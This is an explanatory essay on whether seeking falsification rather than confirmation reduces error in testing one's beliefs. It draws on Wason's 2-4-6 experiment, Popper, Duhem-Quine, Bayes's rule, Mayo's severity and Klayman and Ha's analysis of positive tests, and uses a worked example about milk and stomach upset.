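# Seeking confirmation or falsification when testing one's own beliefs, and whether it reduces error

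## The advice to seek falsification, its terms, and Wason's 2-4-6 experiment

Falsification-seeking means choosing tests because they are likely to show that one's hypothesis is wrong, if it is. Confirmation-seeking means choosing or weighing evidence with the aim, or the effect, of supporting what one already believes. Teachers of science and critical thinking commonly recommend falsification-seeking, on the grounds that people who look for contrary data make fewer errors than people who look for support. That claim is partly a matter of logic and partly one of fact, because people who try to follow the advice might do it badly, or do it well and be wrong just as often.

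"Try to prove yourself wrong" might also mean any of several activities, and evidence that one of them works is not evidence that the others do. Suppose a woman suspects that milk upsets her stomach. She can drink some and wait, which is a positive test: she examines a case that should have the property in question (an upset stomach) if her hypothesis is true. Or she can go a week without milk, which is a negative test, a case that should lack the property. Either test can be a way of seeking falsification, depending on why she picks it, and drinking a large glass of milk may be the most likely way to show her that she is wrong. She can also think of a rival hypothesis, a specific alternative that would explain the evidence so far, such as that perhaps the coffee she always takes with the milk is to blame. She can then drink the coffee black, which is a diagnostic test because its outcomes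 have clearly different probabilities under the two hypotheses.

Francis Bacon complained in the *Novum Organum* of 1620 that people notice the cases that agree with an opinion and pass over the rest. He retold the story of Diagoras the atheist, who looked at a temple's record of people the gods had supposedly saved from shipwreck and asked where he could see those who had called on the gods and died. Bacon wrote that in establishing a general truth "the negative instance is the more forcible of the two", in the Victorian translation included in the James Lind Library's *Francis Bacon's comments on the power of negative observations*. The philosopher Karl Popper turned a similar idea into a rule of method. In 1919 he had noticed that admirers of Marx, Freud and Adler found confirmation wherever they looked, while Einstein's theory of gravitation had just faced a real risk of refutation when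 it was tested during an eclipse. In *Science*, a lecture on what separates science from pseudo-science, Popper (1957) concluded that anyone who looks for confirmations can easily find them, and that every genuine test of a theory is an attempt to refute it. The psychologist Peter Wason, at University College London, asked whether people reason this way. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, took up Bacon's warning and Popper's remedy, and found that most of his students did not reason this way.

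His result soon reached the textbooks. Vallee-Tourangeau and New (1998), in *Rational Hypothesis-Testing Strategies in a Rule Discovery Task*, quote one author who says the students failed because they picked only examples that would confirm their guess, and another who infers that all of us probably hold many false beliefs for the same reason. Bacon and Popper wrote about what evidence is worth. The textbook lesson goes further, to the claim that people would be wrong less often if they tested differently, and Wason's experiment is the usual support for it.

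### The experiment

Wason tested 29 psychology undergraduates, 17 men and 12 women, one at a time. He told each student that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule he had in mind about the relation between three numbers, and asked them to discover it. The students wrote down their own triples, with a reason for choosing each one, and after each triple Wason said whether it conformed. They could see all of this on a record sheet throughout. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. If they were wrong, he told them so and they continued until they found the rule, gave up or had used 45 minutes.

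The hidden rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude". Wason chose it because it is much broader than the rules that 2-4-6 brings to mind. A student who guesses "numbers rising by two" might try 8-10-12, then 14-16-18, then 1-3-5. She would get a yes each time, however many triples of this kind she tried. To learn that her guess is too narrow, she has to try a triple that breaks it, such as 1-4-9, and hear that it also fits the hidden rule.

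Six of the 29 students announced the correct rule at their first attempt. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced anything. Of the 22 who began with a wrong rule, ten got it right at the next announcement, so being told they were wrong helped them considerably. But in more than half of the cases, the first triple after a wrong announcement still fitted the rule that Wason had just rejected. Three students announced the same rule again in new words. One of them had been told that the middle number need not be the mean of the outer two. After three more triples, she proposed that the difference between the first two numbers, added to the second, gives the third, which is the same rule. She gave up after 45 minutes. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025)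 puts the share of people who solve the task at the first attempt at about 20% across earlier studies, about the same as in Wason's experiment.

To compare how the students thought, Wason took each reason a student had written down and checked whether the triple it came with, and each later triple up to the first announcement, was compatible with it. The ratio of incompatible to compatible triples averaged 1.79 among the six students who were right first time and 0.24 among the 22 who were wrong. The six also tried more triples before announcing a rule, 8.0 on average against 3.68, and about a fifth of their triples received a "no", compared with one in 25 for the others. Wason concluded that the successful students had tended to eliminate hypotheses, while the rest had announced their rules based on a few confirming cases.

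The difference is large, but it does not show that the strategy caused the success. The six chose their own strategy, so they may have differed from the others in other ways. For instance, none of them came from the eleven first-year students in the sample. They also worked harder, as Vallee-Tourangeau and New point out, and produced a greater variety of triples. Someone who tries eight varied triples may hit on a revealing one without trying to refute anything. The instructions also asked for the rule from the minimum number of triples, so some of the 22 may have stopped early to follow them.

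The index partly measures persistence. A student who writes *n* triples supplies *n*(*n* + 1)/2 pairings of a reason with its own or a later triple. In *n* of those, the reason is paired with its own triple, which it will normally fit, so the ratio of incompatible to compatible triples cannot normally exceed (*n* − 1)/2. A student who announces a rule after four triples can score at most 1.5, even if every triple contradicts every earlier reason. After eight, the maximum is 3.5. A typical member of the unsuccessful group therefore could not have reached the successful group's average without writing more triples. Persistence cannot explain the whole difference, because 15 of the 22 produced no incompatible triples. But the figures 1.79 and 0.24 exaggerate the difference in how the two groups reasoned.

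The index also rises whenever a student changes her mind. One of the six wrote "even numbers increasing in two's" beside 8-10-12 and "even numbers increasing in four's" beside 2-6-10. Wason's scoring counts the later triple as incompatible with the earlier reason, but by her own description she was trying out a new idea with an example that fitted it. Perhaps she succeeded because she had more ideas, and the incompatible triples were a by-product. Cause and effect may even run the other way. A student who has already thought of "ascending numbers" will naturally try something like 1-17-23, as this one did, and so contradict all her narrower ideas. To separate these possibilities, a researcher has to decide who tries to falsify and who does not. Most experiments that did this before Gorman and Gorman's *A Comparison of Disconfirmatory, Confirmatory and Control Strategies on Wason's 2-4-6 Task*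 (1984) had found no improvement.

### Four kinds of test

N. E. Wetherick had raised an earlier objection in 1962, that Wason could not tell what a student intended by choosing a triple. Nickerson (1998) explains the objection in the review *Confirmation Bias*, using the triple 3-5-7. A student might choose it because it fits "numbers increasing by two" and hope for a yes, or might choose it to rule out "even numbers ascending". The triple and the answer are the same in both cases, but only in the second is the student trying to eliminate a hypothesis. Wason replied with further analyses and experiments, in which some participants gave evidence of understanding falsification and many did not.

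One way to avoid the difficulty is to ask people beforehand which answer they expect. Cowley and Byrne (2005), in *When Falsification is the Only Path to Truth*, use the expected answer to sort tests into four kinds and give an example of each for the hypothesis "even numbers ascending in twos". The last column below adds the answer each example would get under Wason's hidden rule.

| Triple | Kind of test | Answer the tester expects | Aim | Result under "ascending numbers" |
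|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | Positive | Yes | To confirm | Yes: the hypothesis survives |
| 23-25-27 | Negative | No | To confirm | Yes: the hypothesis is false |
| 24-26-28 | Positive | No | To falsify | Yes: the hypothesis survives |
| 5-10-15 | Negative | Yes | To falsify | Yes: the hypothesis is false |

The triple 23-25-27 shows that a negative test isn't always an attempt at falsification. The numbers are odd, so they break the tester's hypothesis, but she expects to hear that they break the hidden rule too, which would agree with her hypothesis. Such tests seem to be common, judging by a 1996 experiment by Fenna Poletiek that Cowley and Byrne describe. Poletiek told some participants to test in a way that would get their hypothesis rejected. Of their tests, 54% were negative tests from which they expected a "no", and another 32% were positive tests from which they expected a "yes".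 A count of negative tests alone would suggest that the participants had largely followed the instruction, but judging by their expectations, they were mostly still trying to confirm their hypothesis.

A tester's expectation doesn't always reveal her aim either. A careful tester may be fairly sure that her hypothesis will survive and still pick 23-25-27 because it would expose an error if there were one. By the definition above, she is seeking falsification, as the advice recommends, but her test would count as confirming under Cowley and Byrne's scheme.

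A test's result doesn't depend on what the tester hoped to find. Under Wason's rule, 23-25-27 yields a falsifying result, one that contradicts the hypothesis, even if she was hoping for support. The triple 24-26-28 leaves the error hidden even if she was sincerely looking for it. Negative tests also differ in usefulness. Vallee-Tourangeau and New compare 6-4-2 with 1-7-23 as ways of challenging a hypothesis of this sort. Neither triple fits the hypothesis, but 6-4-2 descends and gets a "no", as the hypothesis predicts, while 1-7-23 gets a "yes" and refutes it. Negative tests have an advantage here because Wason's rule is so broad. When the true rule is narrower than the guess, positive tests can expose the error.

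### Where bias enters, and two kinds of error

Confirmation bias is a tendency to search for, interpret or remember evidence in ways that favour an existing belief. The glossary entry *Confirmation bias* from FORRT, a project that teaches open research methods, also covers all three. Nickerson adds that the term usually refers to selectivity people are unaware of, so a barrister who deliberately builds a one-sided case is not an example.

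When searching for evidence, people trying to find out whether a stranger is an extrovert sometimes ask questions that introverts and extroverts would answer in much the same way, then take the answers as support. For interpretation, Nickerson cites a 1983 experiment in which John Darley and Paget Gross showed two groups the same videotape of a child taking an academic test. Viewers who believed that the child came from a well-off background rated her abilities above her grade level, while those who believed the opposite rated them below it. As for memory, Deanna Kuhn found that people she asked to recall their theories and the related evidence were likely to remember the two as agreeing better than they had.

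A person can be fair at one stage of testing a belief and biased at another, for example by looking hard for contrary evidence and then explaining it away. Wason's task tests almost entirely how people search for evidence. Participants had a record sheet, so they relied little on memory, and a plain "yes" or "no" is hard to misread, although Nickerson remarks that participants took a "yes" as much stronger support than it was. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how people treat unwelcome evidence about their politics or health once they have it.

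"Error" can also mean two things, reaching a wrong conclusion or placing more or less confidence in a conclusion than it deserves. Wason's students made both kinds of error. He had asked them to wait until they were highly confident before announcing a rule, but 22 of the 28 who announced one were wrong the first time, and those who made a single wrong announcement expressed considerable surprise. He did not ask them to rate their confidence numerically, so the gap between their confidence and their accuracy can't be measured.

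When people state their confidence as a number, one can measure their calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of such judgements that prove true. Someone who is 90% sure of each of ten claims, of which seven are true, is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The Brier score measures the quality of such judgements. The version that the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* recommends for yes-or-no questions is the average of (*f* − *o*)² over all the claims, where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1. In the example, each of the seven true claims adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total, and each of the three false ones adds 0.9² = 0.81. The total is 2.50, so the score is 0.25, the same as if she had said 50% every time.

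Had she held the same ten claims at 70%, the true ones would have added 0.09 each and the false ones 0.49, for a total of 2.10 and a score of 0.21. (Brier (1950) devised the score for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. His original version counts the errors on "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives 0.42 for an equivalent case.) Her score improves from 0.25 to 0.21 even though she still accepts all ten claims and three are still false. If self-doubt led her to lower her confidence to 50%, her score would return to 0.25. A habit of looking for one's own mistakes could thus improve calibration without correcting any conclusions, and too much of it could make calibration worse.

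People can be well calibrated without knowing which of their beliefs are true. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, notes that a forecaster who gave the long-term frequency of rain as the probability every day would be well calibrated, even with no idea which days would be wet. Similarly, the woman who holds all ten claims at 70% is well calibrated but has no idea which three are false. If she could identify those three and put 0% on them and 100% on the rest, she would be no better calibrated, but her score would drop from 0.21 to 0.

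## Logic and probability: what a passed or failed test shows

To find out which of her ten claims are false, she has to test them. Suppose one is that milk upsets her stomach. If she drinks some milk and falls ill, or feels fine, how much should she change her mind?

### Popper's asymmetry and the Duhem-Quine problem

Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* describes an asymmetry between verifiability and falsifiability. "All swans are white" covers every swan past, present and future, so no number of white swans can prove it, but one black swan refutes it. The refuting argument is valid and is called modus tollens: if the theory is true, the next swan will be white; it is not white; so the theory is false. The corresponding argument from a success is invalid, because the next swan could be white even if the theory is false. In Popper's view, surviving hard tests shows that a theory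 can withstand them, but gives no reason to think it true or even probable.

The asymmetry holds for universal claims and is reversed for claims that something exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* uses the example of unicorns, whose existence could be proved by finding one but not disproved by any number of failed searches. Many everyday beliefs are neither kind of claim. If the woman thinks that milk *usually* upsets her stomach, drinking one glass without feeling ill doesn't contradict her belief.

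Even a universal claim is harder to refute than the swan example suggests, because a prediction rarely follows from one hypothesis alone. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this objection in 1906. Newton had supposed that light consists of tiny projectiles. This idea, together with several assumptions about how matter attracts and repels the projectiles, implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water. Duhem points out in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that this result showed Newton's system contained at least one error, but not that the error was the idea of projectiles. In another of his examples, Otto Wiener's experiment seemed to refute Franz Neumann's claim about the direction in which polarized light vibrates. Henri Poincaré then showed that physicists could keep the claim if they changed their assumption about what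 the intensity of light measures.

Duhem confined the argument mainly to physics. The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended it to all knowledge in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), writing that "any statement can be held true come what may" if people adjust enough of their other beliefs, even by pleading hallucination. Philosophers call the combined argument the Duhem-Quine thesis. The woman who feels fine after her milk could likewise decide that the glass was too small, that the carton was lactose-free, or that she hadn't waited long enough.

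Popper had already conceded the logical point. "No conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced", he wrote in a passage reprinted in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959). He responded by proposing rules for how scientists should act. Under these rules, they may add an auxiliary hypothesis to save a theory only if the addition makes the whole easier to test. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, calculated that planet's position, and found Neptune there in 1846. Similarly, the woman may blame the carton if she is willing to predict what will happen when she opens an ordinary one.

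Popper also held that a few stray observations don't refute a theory, and that scientists should reject it only when they find a reproducible effect that contradicts it. The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2018) gives an example in *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction*. Biologists believed that every infectious agent had nucleic acid, but Stanley Prusiner, who was studying kuru and related brain diseases, found that his infectious preparations contained protein and no nucleic acid. He and his colleagues had not set out to refute the principle, and he first thought that he had made a mistake. But the result kept coming back, and experimenters eventually used the protein to transmit disease to animals. A determined critic could still suppose that some nucleic acid was involved, but Mayo argues that holding out in this way would have prevented biologists from learning more about these diseases.

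The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists are more stubborn than Popper's rules allow, and often with good reason. He imagined astronomers before Einstein discovering a planet whose orbit doesn't fit Newton's laws. They would blame an unseen planet or a dust cloud, and if they found neither, they would still keep Newton's laws because they had nothing better. Something similar had happened with Mercury. Urbain Le Verrier, who had predicted Neptune's position, also predicted a planet inside Mercury's orbit. Nobody ever found it, and physicists kept Newton's theory until Einstein offered another. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) therefore proposed judging a whole series of theories, or research programme, rather than a single theory. Scientists in a programme protect a central set of ideas by adjusting the assumptions around it.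 The programme progresses as long as the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerates when they only explain failures after the event. On this view, a failed test counts for much more against a theory when a rival would have passed it.

### Weak tests, strong tests and Bayes's rule

Popper's and Lakatos's rules leave open how much confidence the woman should lose after a single failure. Bayes's rule, a theorem of probability, gives a figure:

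posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gives her belief before the test, and the posterior odds are the odds she should give it after seeing the result. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the belief is true, divided by its probability if the belief is false.

She is 70% sure that milk is to blame, so her prior odds are 7 to 3. She could test this by drinking her usual milky coffee. She puts the chance of falling ill at 0.95 if milk is the cause and 0.80 if it isn't, since the coffee may well be the cause instead. Or she could drink a large glass of milk on its own, where she puts the chance at 0.90 if milk is the cause and 0.20 if it isn't. Her belief passes either test if she falls ill.

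| | Milky coffee (weak test) | Glass of milk (strong test) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pass if the belief is true | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Chance of a pass if the belief is false | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.19 | 4.5 |
| Likelihood ratio of a failure | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Her confidence after a pass | 73% | 91% |
| Her confidence after a failure | 37% | 23% |
| Chance that she ends on the wrong side | 27.5% | 13% |

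If the glass of milk makes her ill, her odds become 7/3 × 4.5, or 10.5 to 1, which is 91% confidence. She is in error if she ends up more than 50% sure of a false belief or less than 50% sure of a true one. Without a test, the chance of error is 30%. With the glass of milk, there is a 6% chance (0.3 × 0.2) that her belief is false but passes and a 7% chance (0.7 × 0.1) that it is true but fails, or 13% in total. For the milky coffee, these chances are 24% and 3.5%, or 27.5% in total. If she could test each of her ten claims as well as the glass of milk tests this one, she could expect 1.3 errors instead of three. Her expected Brier score would fall from 0.21 to 0.11, or to 0.20 if all the tests were as weak as the coffee.

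Both of these are positive tests, since she drinks milk and her hypothesis predicts illness. Bayes's rule doesn't use whether a test is positive or negative, only the two probabilities of the result. Making the prediction more precise can improve a test. "I'll be ill within two hours" is less likely to come true by luck than "I'll be ill at some point this week", so a false belief is less likely to pass.

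A black swan is an extreme case of the same rule. If "all swans are white" is true, the probability of meeting a black one is zero, so the likelihood ratio is zero and meeting one reduces the belief's probability to zero, however confident one was before. In practice the probability is seldom exactly zero because of the Duhem-Quine problem. The woman allows a 0.10 chance that a glass of milk will leave her well even if milk is the cause, to cover unusual cartons and slow reactions. If she had started out 90% sure, one failure of the strong test would leave her 53% sure, and a second would leave her 12% sure. This supports Popper's demand for a reproducible effect, but only if the two failures are independent, since a second glass from the same lactose-free carton would add no evidence.

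Popper rejected this use of probability. He held that every universal law has a probability of zero. If so, no likelihood ratio can raise that probability, and a thousand white swans add nothing to the case for "all swans are white". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Urbach objected that a law that has survived every test and a law that has already failed would then both have a probability of zero. Wesley Salmon asked why anyone should rely on a well-tested theory to predict the future if its past successes are no evidence for it. The woman needs an answer to Salmon's question because she has to decide whether to order milk tomorrow.

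### Why nobody can plan to be confirmed

Before she drinks the glass of milk, she can calculate how confident she should expect to be afterwards. There is a 69% chance that she will fall ill and be 91% sure, and a 31% chance that she will stay well and be 23% sure. The average is 0.69 × 0.913 + 0.31 × 0.226 = 0.70, which is her present confidence. For the milky coffee it is 0.905 × 0.735 + 0.095 × 0.368, which is also 0.70. For every test, the average confidence she should expect afterwards equals her confidence beforehand, a principle some writers call the conservation of expected evidence. She can choose the coffee because it will probably support her belief, but that result would raise her confidence by less than four percentage points, and this gain is balanced by about a one-in-ten chance that her confidence will fall by 33 points.

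So if she expects a test to leave her more confident on average, she must be planning to misread one of the results. Suppose she counts the result as evidence when a glass of milk makes her ill, but explains it away when the milk doesn't, and stays at 70%. Her average confidence after the test will be 0.69 × 91.3% + 0.31 × 70%, or about 85%, although only 70% of such beliefs are true. She will be overconfident by 15 points and wrong just as often as if she had never run the test. Her excuses could be right, as Duhem and Quine would insist, but she already allowed for them when she set a 0.10 chance that the milk wouldn't make her ill even if her belief were true, so using them again after the test counts them twice.

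### Whether seeking falsification and seeking strong confirmation differ

The glass of milk is the better test both for exposing an error and for gaining support. Poletiek (2001), in *Hypothesis-testing behaviour*, argues that this is generally so, and that the two rival philosophies of testing, falsificationism and verificationism, reduce to a single principle when someone has to choose a test in practice. Popper's later work suggests the same. In 1963 he described a severe test as one whose predicted result would be very improbable given what people knew before the theory. Poletiek (2009), in *Popper's Severity of Test as an intuitive probabilistic model of hypothesis testing*, prefers this measure to Popper's purely logical account of falsification.

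In the simplest case, the hypothesis strictly implies the prediction, so a true belief is certain to pass. Let *q* be the chance that a false belief passes. A person who wants to catch errors will try to maximize 1 − *q*, the chance that a false belief fails, while a person who wants strong support will try to maximize 1/*q*, the likelihood ratio of a pass. Both quantities are largest when *q* is smallest, so the two people will choose the same test.

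But a person who seeks confirmation may care more about getting a supporting result than about how strong that evidence is. Poletiek and Berndsen (2000), in *Hypothesis testing as risk behaviour with regard to beliefs*, compare the tester to a gambler, who weighs the chance of winning against the size of the prize. They count a strategy as confirmatory if it maximizes either the probability of a supporting result or its value as evidence. The milky coffee is more likely to give a supporting result, but a pass with the glass of milk would be stronger evidence. No test can maximize both, because her confidence after a pass can't exceed her prior confidence divided by the overall chance of a pass. If she is 70% confident in a belief and it has a 90.5% chance of passing, a pass can raise her confidence to 77% at most. The equivalence therefore doesn't extend to people who choose tests because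 they expect their beliefs to pass.

Poletiek's equivalence also breaks down when true beliefs can fail. A true belief might pass a very demanding test with probability 0.30, and a false one with probability 0.01. A pass would make the woman almost 99% sure, which is surer than the glass of milk could make her. A false belief would nearly always fail, but so would most true ones, so a failure would only lower her confidence to 62%. She would think her belief more likely true than false whatever the result, and her chance of being wrong would still be 30%. A true belief might pass a lenient test with probability 0.99, and a false one with probability 0.70. This test offers the strongest refutation, since a failure would lower her confidence to 7%, but most false beliefs would pass and she would end up wrong 21.7% of the time. The glass of milk would lead to fewer errors than either. Of these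 three tests, someone who wanted the strongest confirmation would therefore pick the demanding one, someone who wanted the strongest refutation would pick the lenient one, and someone who wanted to make the fewest errors would pick the glass of milk. Poletiek's equivalence holds exactly in the case that Popper's logic describes, where a true theory cannot fail, and is only a rough guide elsewhere.

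Motives may matter again when experimenters observe and record the result. Duhem quotes the physiologist Claude Bernard, who thought that people with too much faith in their own theories observe badly because they want to see confirmation. He added that people who experiment only to destroy someone else's theory observe just as badly, because they record only what suits that purpose. Bernard wanted experimenters to check ideas without a stake in either outcome.

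### Severity and rival hypotheses

Mayo turns Popper's idea of severe tests into a two-part requirement. Data support a claim only if they agree with it and the claim would very probably not have passed the test so well if it were false. In the example, a false belief fails the test with a glass of milk 80% of the time but the test with milky coffee only 20% of the time, so passing the coffee test is poor evidence by this standard too. Scientists usually want a test that a false claim would fail more than 80% of the time. Rubin (2025) explains that, on Mayo's account, a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate can support a claim with a severity of at least 0.95, provided that the error rate is relevant to the claim and the statistical assumptions roughly hold.

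Severity depends on the whole procedure, including what the tester would have done if the result had been different. Suppose the woman drinks a glass of milk every day for up to five days, stops as soon as she feels ill, and tells a friend only that the milk made her ill. If the days are independent, a false belief has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of passing, and a true one is almost certain to pass. A friend who assumes she tried only once will be 91% sure that milk is to blame, when the full procedure justifies only 78%. The Dutch committees that investigated the social psychologist Diederik Stapel's fraud criticized this practice, among others. Mayo quotes their rule that researchers must give facts that might refute a hypothesis at least as good a chance of emerging as facts that confirm it.

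Bayes's rule also gives the right answer here if the friend knows about the five days. It differs from severity in using prior odds. A belief that starts with a probability of only 1% rises to about 4% if it passes the strong test. Mayo uses probability to describe how capable the test is of finding errors, not to measure how far anyone should believe the claim. A Bayesian would reply that a person who has to act on the claim needs to know that it is still probably false. Mayo criticizes Bayesians on the ground that a low probability for the data isn't enough to refute a hypothesis. Any particular sequence of 20 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about one in a million, but that low probability isn't evidence that the coin is biased. Bayesians can avoid this problem by comparing hypotheses, but Mayo objects that finding one hypothesis better supported than another doesn't amount to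 rejecting either. They could add a rule for rejecting hypotheses whose probability falls low enough, but they would then have to show that the rule isn't often wrong. Mayo (2006) similarly objects that Popper's followers recommend theories that have survived severe criticism without showing that any of their methods of criticism is severe.

To know how severe a test is, the woman needs the chance of a pass if her belief is false, and that depends on what else might be true. Suppose she has never considered coffee as a possible cause. She might then think that she has only a 0.20 chance of falling ill after a milky coffee if milk isn't the cause. When she does fall ill, she will be 92% sure that it was the milk. Considering coffee would lower that to 73% before she ran any new test, and would also suggest a glass of milk without coffee as the next test.

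The geologist Thomas Chamberlin recommended this habit in an 1890 essay on the method of multiple working hypotheses. He thought that a scientist with a single theory comes to love it as a parent loves a child, and that the remedy was to consider several hypotheses and favour none of them. He also noted that several causes may act together, so the hypotheses need not exclude one another. Milk and coffee, for example, might both upset the woman's stomach. The biophysicist John Platt turned the method into a routine in *Strong Inference*, a 1964 article in *Science*. The scientist lists the alternative hypotheses, devises an experiment in which every possible outcome would exclude at least one of them, carries it out cleanly, and repeats the process with those that remain. Platt credited this routine with the rapid progress of molecular biology and high-energy physics. His evidence was a set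 of examples from successful fields, which can't show that the routine made them successful.

Chamberlin's and Platt's methods both require a list of specific rival hypotheses, which Popper's asymmetry and Mayo's severity don't strictly require. Eliminating every other hypothesis on the list proves the last one only if the list is complete. Duhem argued for this reason that no experiment in physics can establish a theory by refuting its competitor. Popper agreed that such an experiment can't verify the remaining theory, but maintained that it can still refute the competitor. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2014) criticizes a related mistake in ordinary research, the step from "B is rejected" to "A is supported" when B is a straw man that nobody believed. Rejecting such a B hardly tests A, the hypothesis that the researcher actually holds.

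The advice to seek falsification is therefore sound to the extent that it leads people to choose diagnostic tests. The arithmetic provides no general reason to prefer negative tests, or a sceptical frame of mind, over a positive test with the same likelihood ratios. It also assumes that the tester can estimate both probabilities, think of the coffee as another possible explanation, and accept the result if she feels fine after the milk.

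## Mathematical models: which strategy exposes more errors

If the woman is wrong about milk, the evidence could come from meals that contain milk or from meals that don't. Wason's experiment seems to suggest checking the meals without milk, where she expects no effect. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, worked out when this is good advice and concluded that for many ordinary beliefs it is better to check the cases where one does expect the effect.

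They consider hypotheses meant to pick out all the cases with some property and no others. Such a hypothesis can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a case that fits the hypothesis but lacks the property, like a milky meal that leaves the woman well. A false negative is a case that has the property but doesn't fit the hypothesis, like a meal without milk that makes her ill. Positive tests can reveal only false positives, and negative tests only false negatives. Which test can falsify a hypothesis therefore depends on how the cases that fit it relate to the cases that have the property. There are five possible relationships, shown here for someone who guesses "numbers rising by two" in a game like Wason's.

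| The guess is... | Example of a true rule | Positive test that falsifies | Negative test that falsifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Ascending numbers | None | 1-4-9 |
| Partly right | Three even numbers | 1-3-5 | 4-6-2 |
| Too broad | Even numbers rising by two | 1-3-5 | None |
| Entirely wrong | Descending numbers | Any | 6-4-2 |
| Correct | Numbers rising by two | None | None |

Wason's students could not have been entirely wrong, because they knew that 2-4-6 fitted the rule. Their guesses were typically too narrow, but someone whose guess was too broad would never find the mistake by running negative tests.

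Outside the laboratory, people seldom know which of the five situations they are in. Klayman and Ha imagine a manufacturer who believes that television commercials are the way to sell his products. If any visual advertising would work, his commercials will keep succeeding, and he will learn that he is wrong only by trying something he expects to fail, such as magazines. If only prime-time commercials work, he will learn nothing from trying magazines and needs to see a daytime commercial fail. If humour is what works, he could discover his error by testing either television commercials or magazine advertisements.

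### Why rare properties favour positive tests

The manufacturer can still make a reasoned choice between the two tests. Write *t* for having the property and *h* for fitting the hypothesis. The false-positive rate, *z*+ = *p*(not *t* | *h*), is the chance that a positive test will falsify the hypothesis. The false-negative rate, *z*− = *p*(*t* | not *h*), is the chance that a negative test will. Every case with the property either fits the hypothesis or doesn't, so

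*p*(*t*) = *p*(*h*)(1 − *z*+) + *p*(not *h*) *z*−

and rearranging gives

*z*+ = 1 − [*p*(*t*) − *p*(not *h*) *z*−] / *p*(*h*).

A tester who knew either error rate would already know that her hypothesis was wrong. But she may well know roughly how common the property is, and how many cases her hypothesis covers. Klayman and Ha assume that these two numbers are usually similar, since few people take seriously a theory of schizophrenia that predicts ten times too many patients. If *p*(*h*) = *p*(*t*), the equation reduces to

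*z*+ / *z*− = (1 − *p*(*t*)) / *p*(*t*).

A positive test is then more likely to falsify the hypothesis whenever fewer than half of all cases have the property.

Suppose that the woman eats 1,000 meals in a year, that 100 of them make her ill, and that 100 contain milk. Fifty of the meals with milk make her ill, and so do 50 of the others. A positive test, eating a meal with milk, has a 50/100 = 0.5 chance of exposing the error in her hypothesis. A negative test, eating a meal without milk, has a 50/900 chance, or about 0.056, because there are as many false negatives as false positives but they are spread among nine times as many meals. After five randomly chosen positive tests, there is only a 3% chance that she will have found no error. After five negative tests, the chance is 75%.

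Klayman and Ha argue that most properties people investigate are rare in this sense. They suggest that if 80% of the population had a disease, researchers would probably study immunity instead, and the target would again be in the minority.

The woman is also more likely to find a false negative by checking what she ate on days when she was ill than by eating a meal without milk and waiting. Half of the 100 meals that made her ill contained no milk, so each one she checks has a 0.5 chance of exposing a false negative, nine times the chance from a negative test. Klayman and Ha group this method with positive testing because both examine cases where the property is present or expected. They recommend that meteorologists do both, visiting places with the weather thought to cause tornadoes and places where tornadoes have struck.

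Real data are noisier than this, and even the best possible rule may make some mistakes. For this situation, Klayman and Ha calculate how much each kind of test should be expected to change the tester's belief. They find that she should choose the test whose chance of failure most exceeds the best rule's error rate for the same kind of case. If the best rule about milk would still be wrong about 40% of milky meals and 4.4% of the others, the margins are 0.10 and 0.011. She learns a fifth as much from each test as before, but the positive test is still nine times as useful as the negative one.

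### Why Wason's task is different, and what errors cost

Wason's rule is an exception because the hypothesis is far too narrow, not because ascending numbers are common. Three numbers picked at random from a large range have only about a one-in-six chance of ascending. The numbers from 1 to 100 form a million possible triples, of which 161,700 ascend and only 96 rise by two. The guess that the numbers must rise by two therefore covers less than a thousandth of the true set and lies entirely inside it, so *z*+ is zero and *z*− is about 0.16. A student who picked negative tests at random would need about six, on average, to discover the mistake.

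When the hypothesis and the property differ in size, the tester has to consider which is larger. If the property is rare and the hypothesis is somewhat too broad, positive tests are still more likely than negative tests to falsify it, provided the hypothesis covers no more than half of all cases. If the hypothesis is too narrow, the better test depends on the particular error rates. A person who has only one example, as Wason's students did, should suspect that her guess is too specific, so negative tests are more useful to her than to someone who has seen how common the property is.

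The choice of strategy can also depend on how harmful each error is. A personnel director may worry more about hiring someone incompetent than about turning away a good applicant, and should look for failures among the people who seemed suitable. A doctor controlling a dangerous infection should worry more about missed cases and re-examine people who tested negative. In the milk example, where a positive test is nine times as likely to find an error, negative tests become the better choice once a false negative is more than nine times as harmful as a false positive.

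Tests can also be hard to carry out. A university can easily see how the students it admitted turned out, but to test its judgement of the ones it rejected, it would have to admit some of them. Klayman and Ha, drawing on earlier work by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, point out that an admissions panel that checks only the students it admitted learns only about its false positives, the students it should have rejected. It may keep tightening its criteria to remove them without discovering how many good students it turns away. But if few applicants could succeed and the panel admits about the right number, its acceptances are more likely to be mistaken than its rejections, so positive tests, which check only the admitted students, can be adequate.

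### Sparse hypotheses and single predictions

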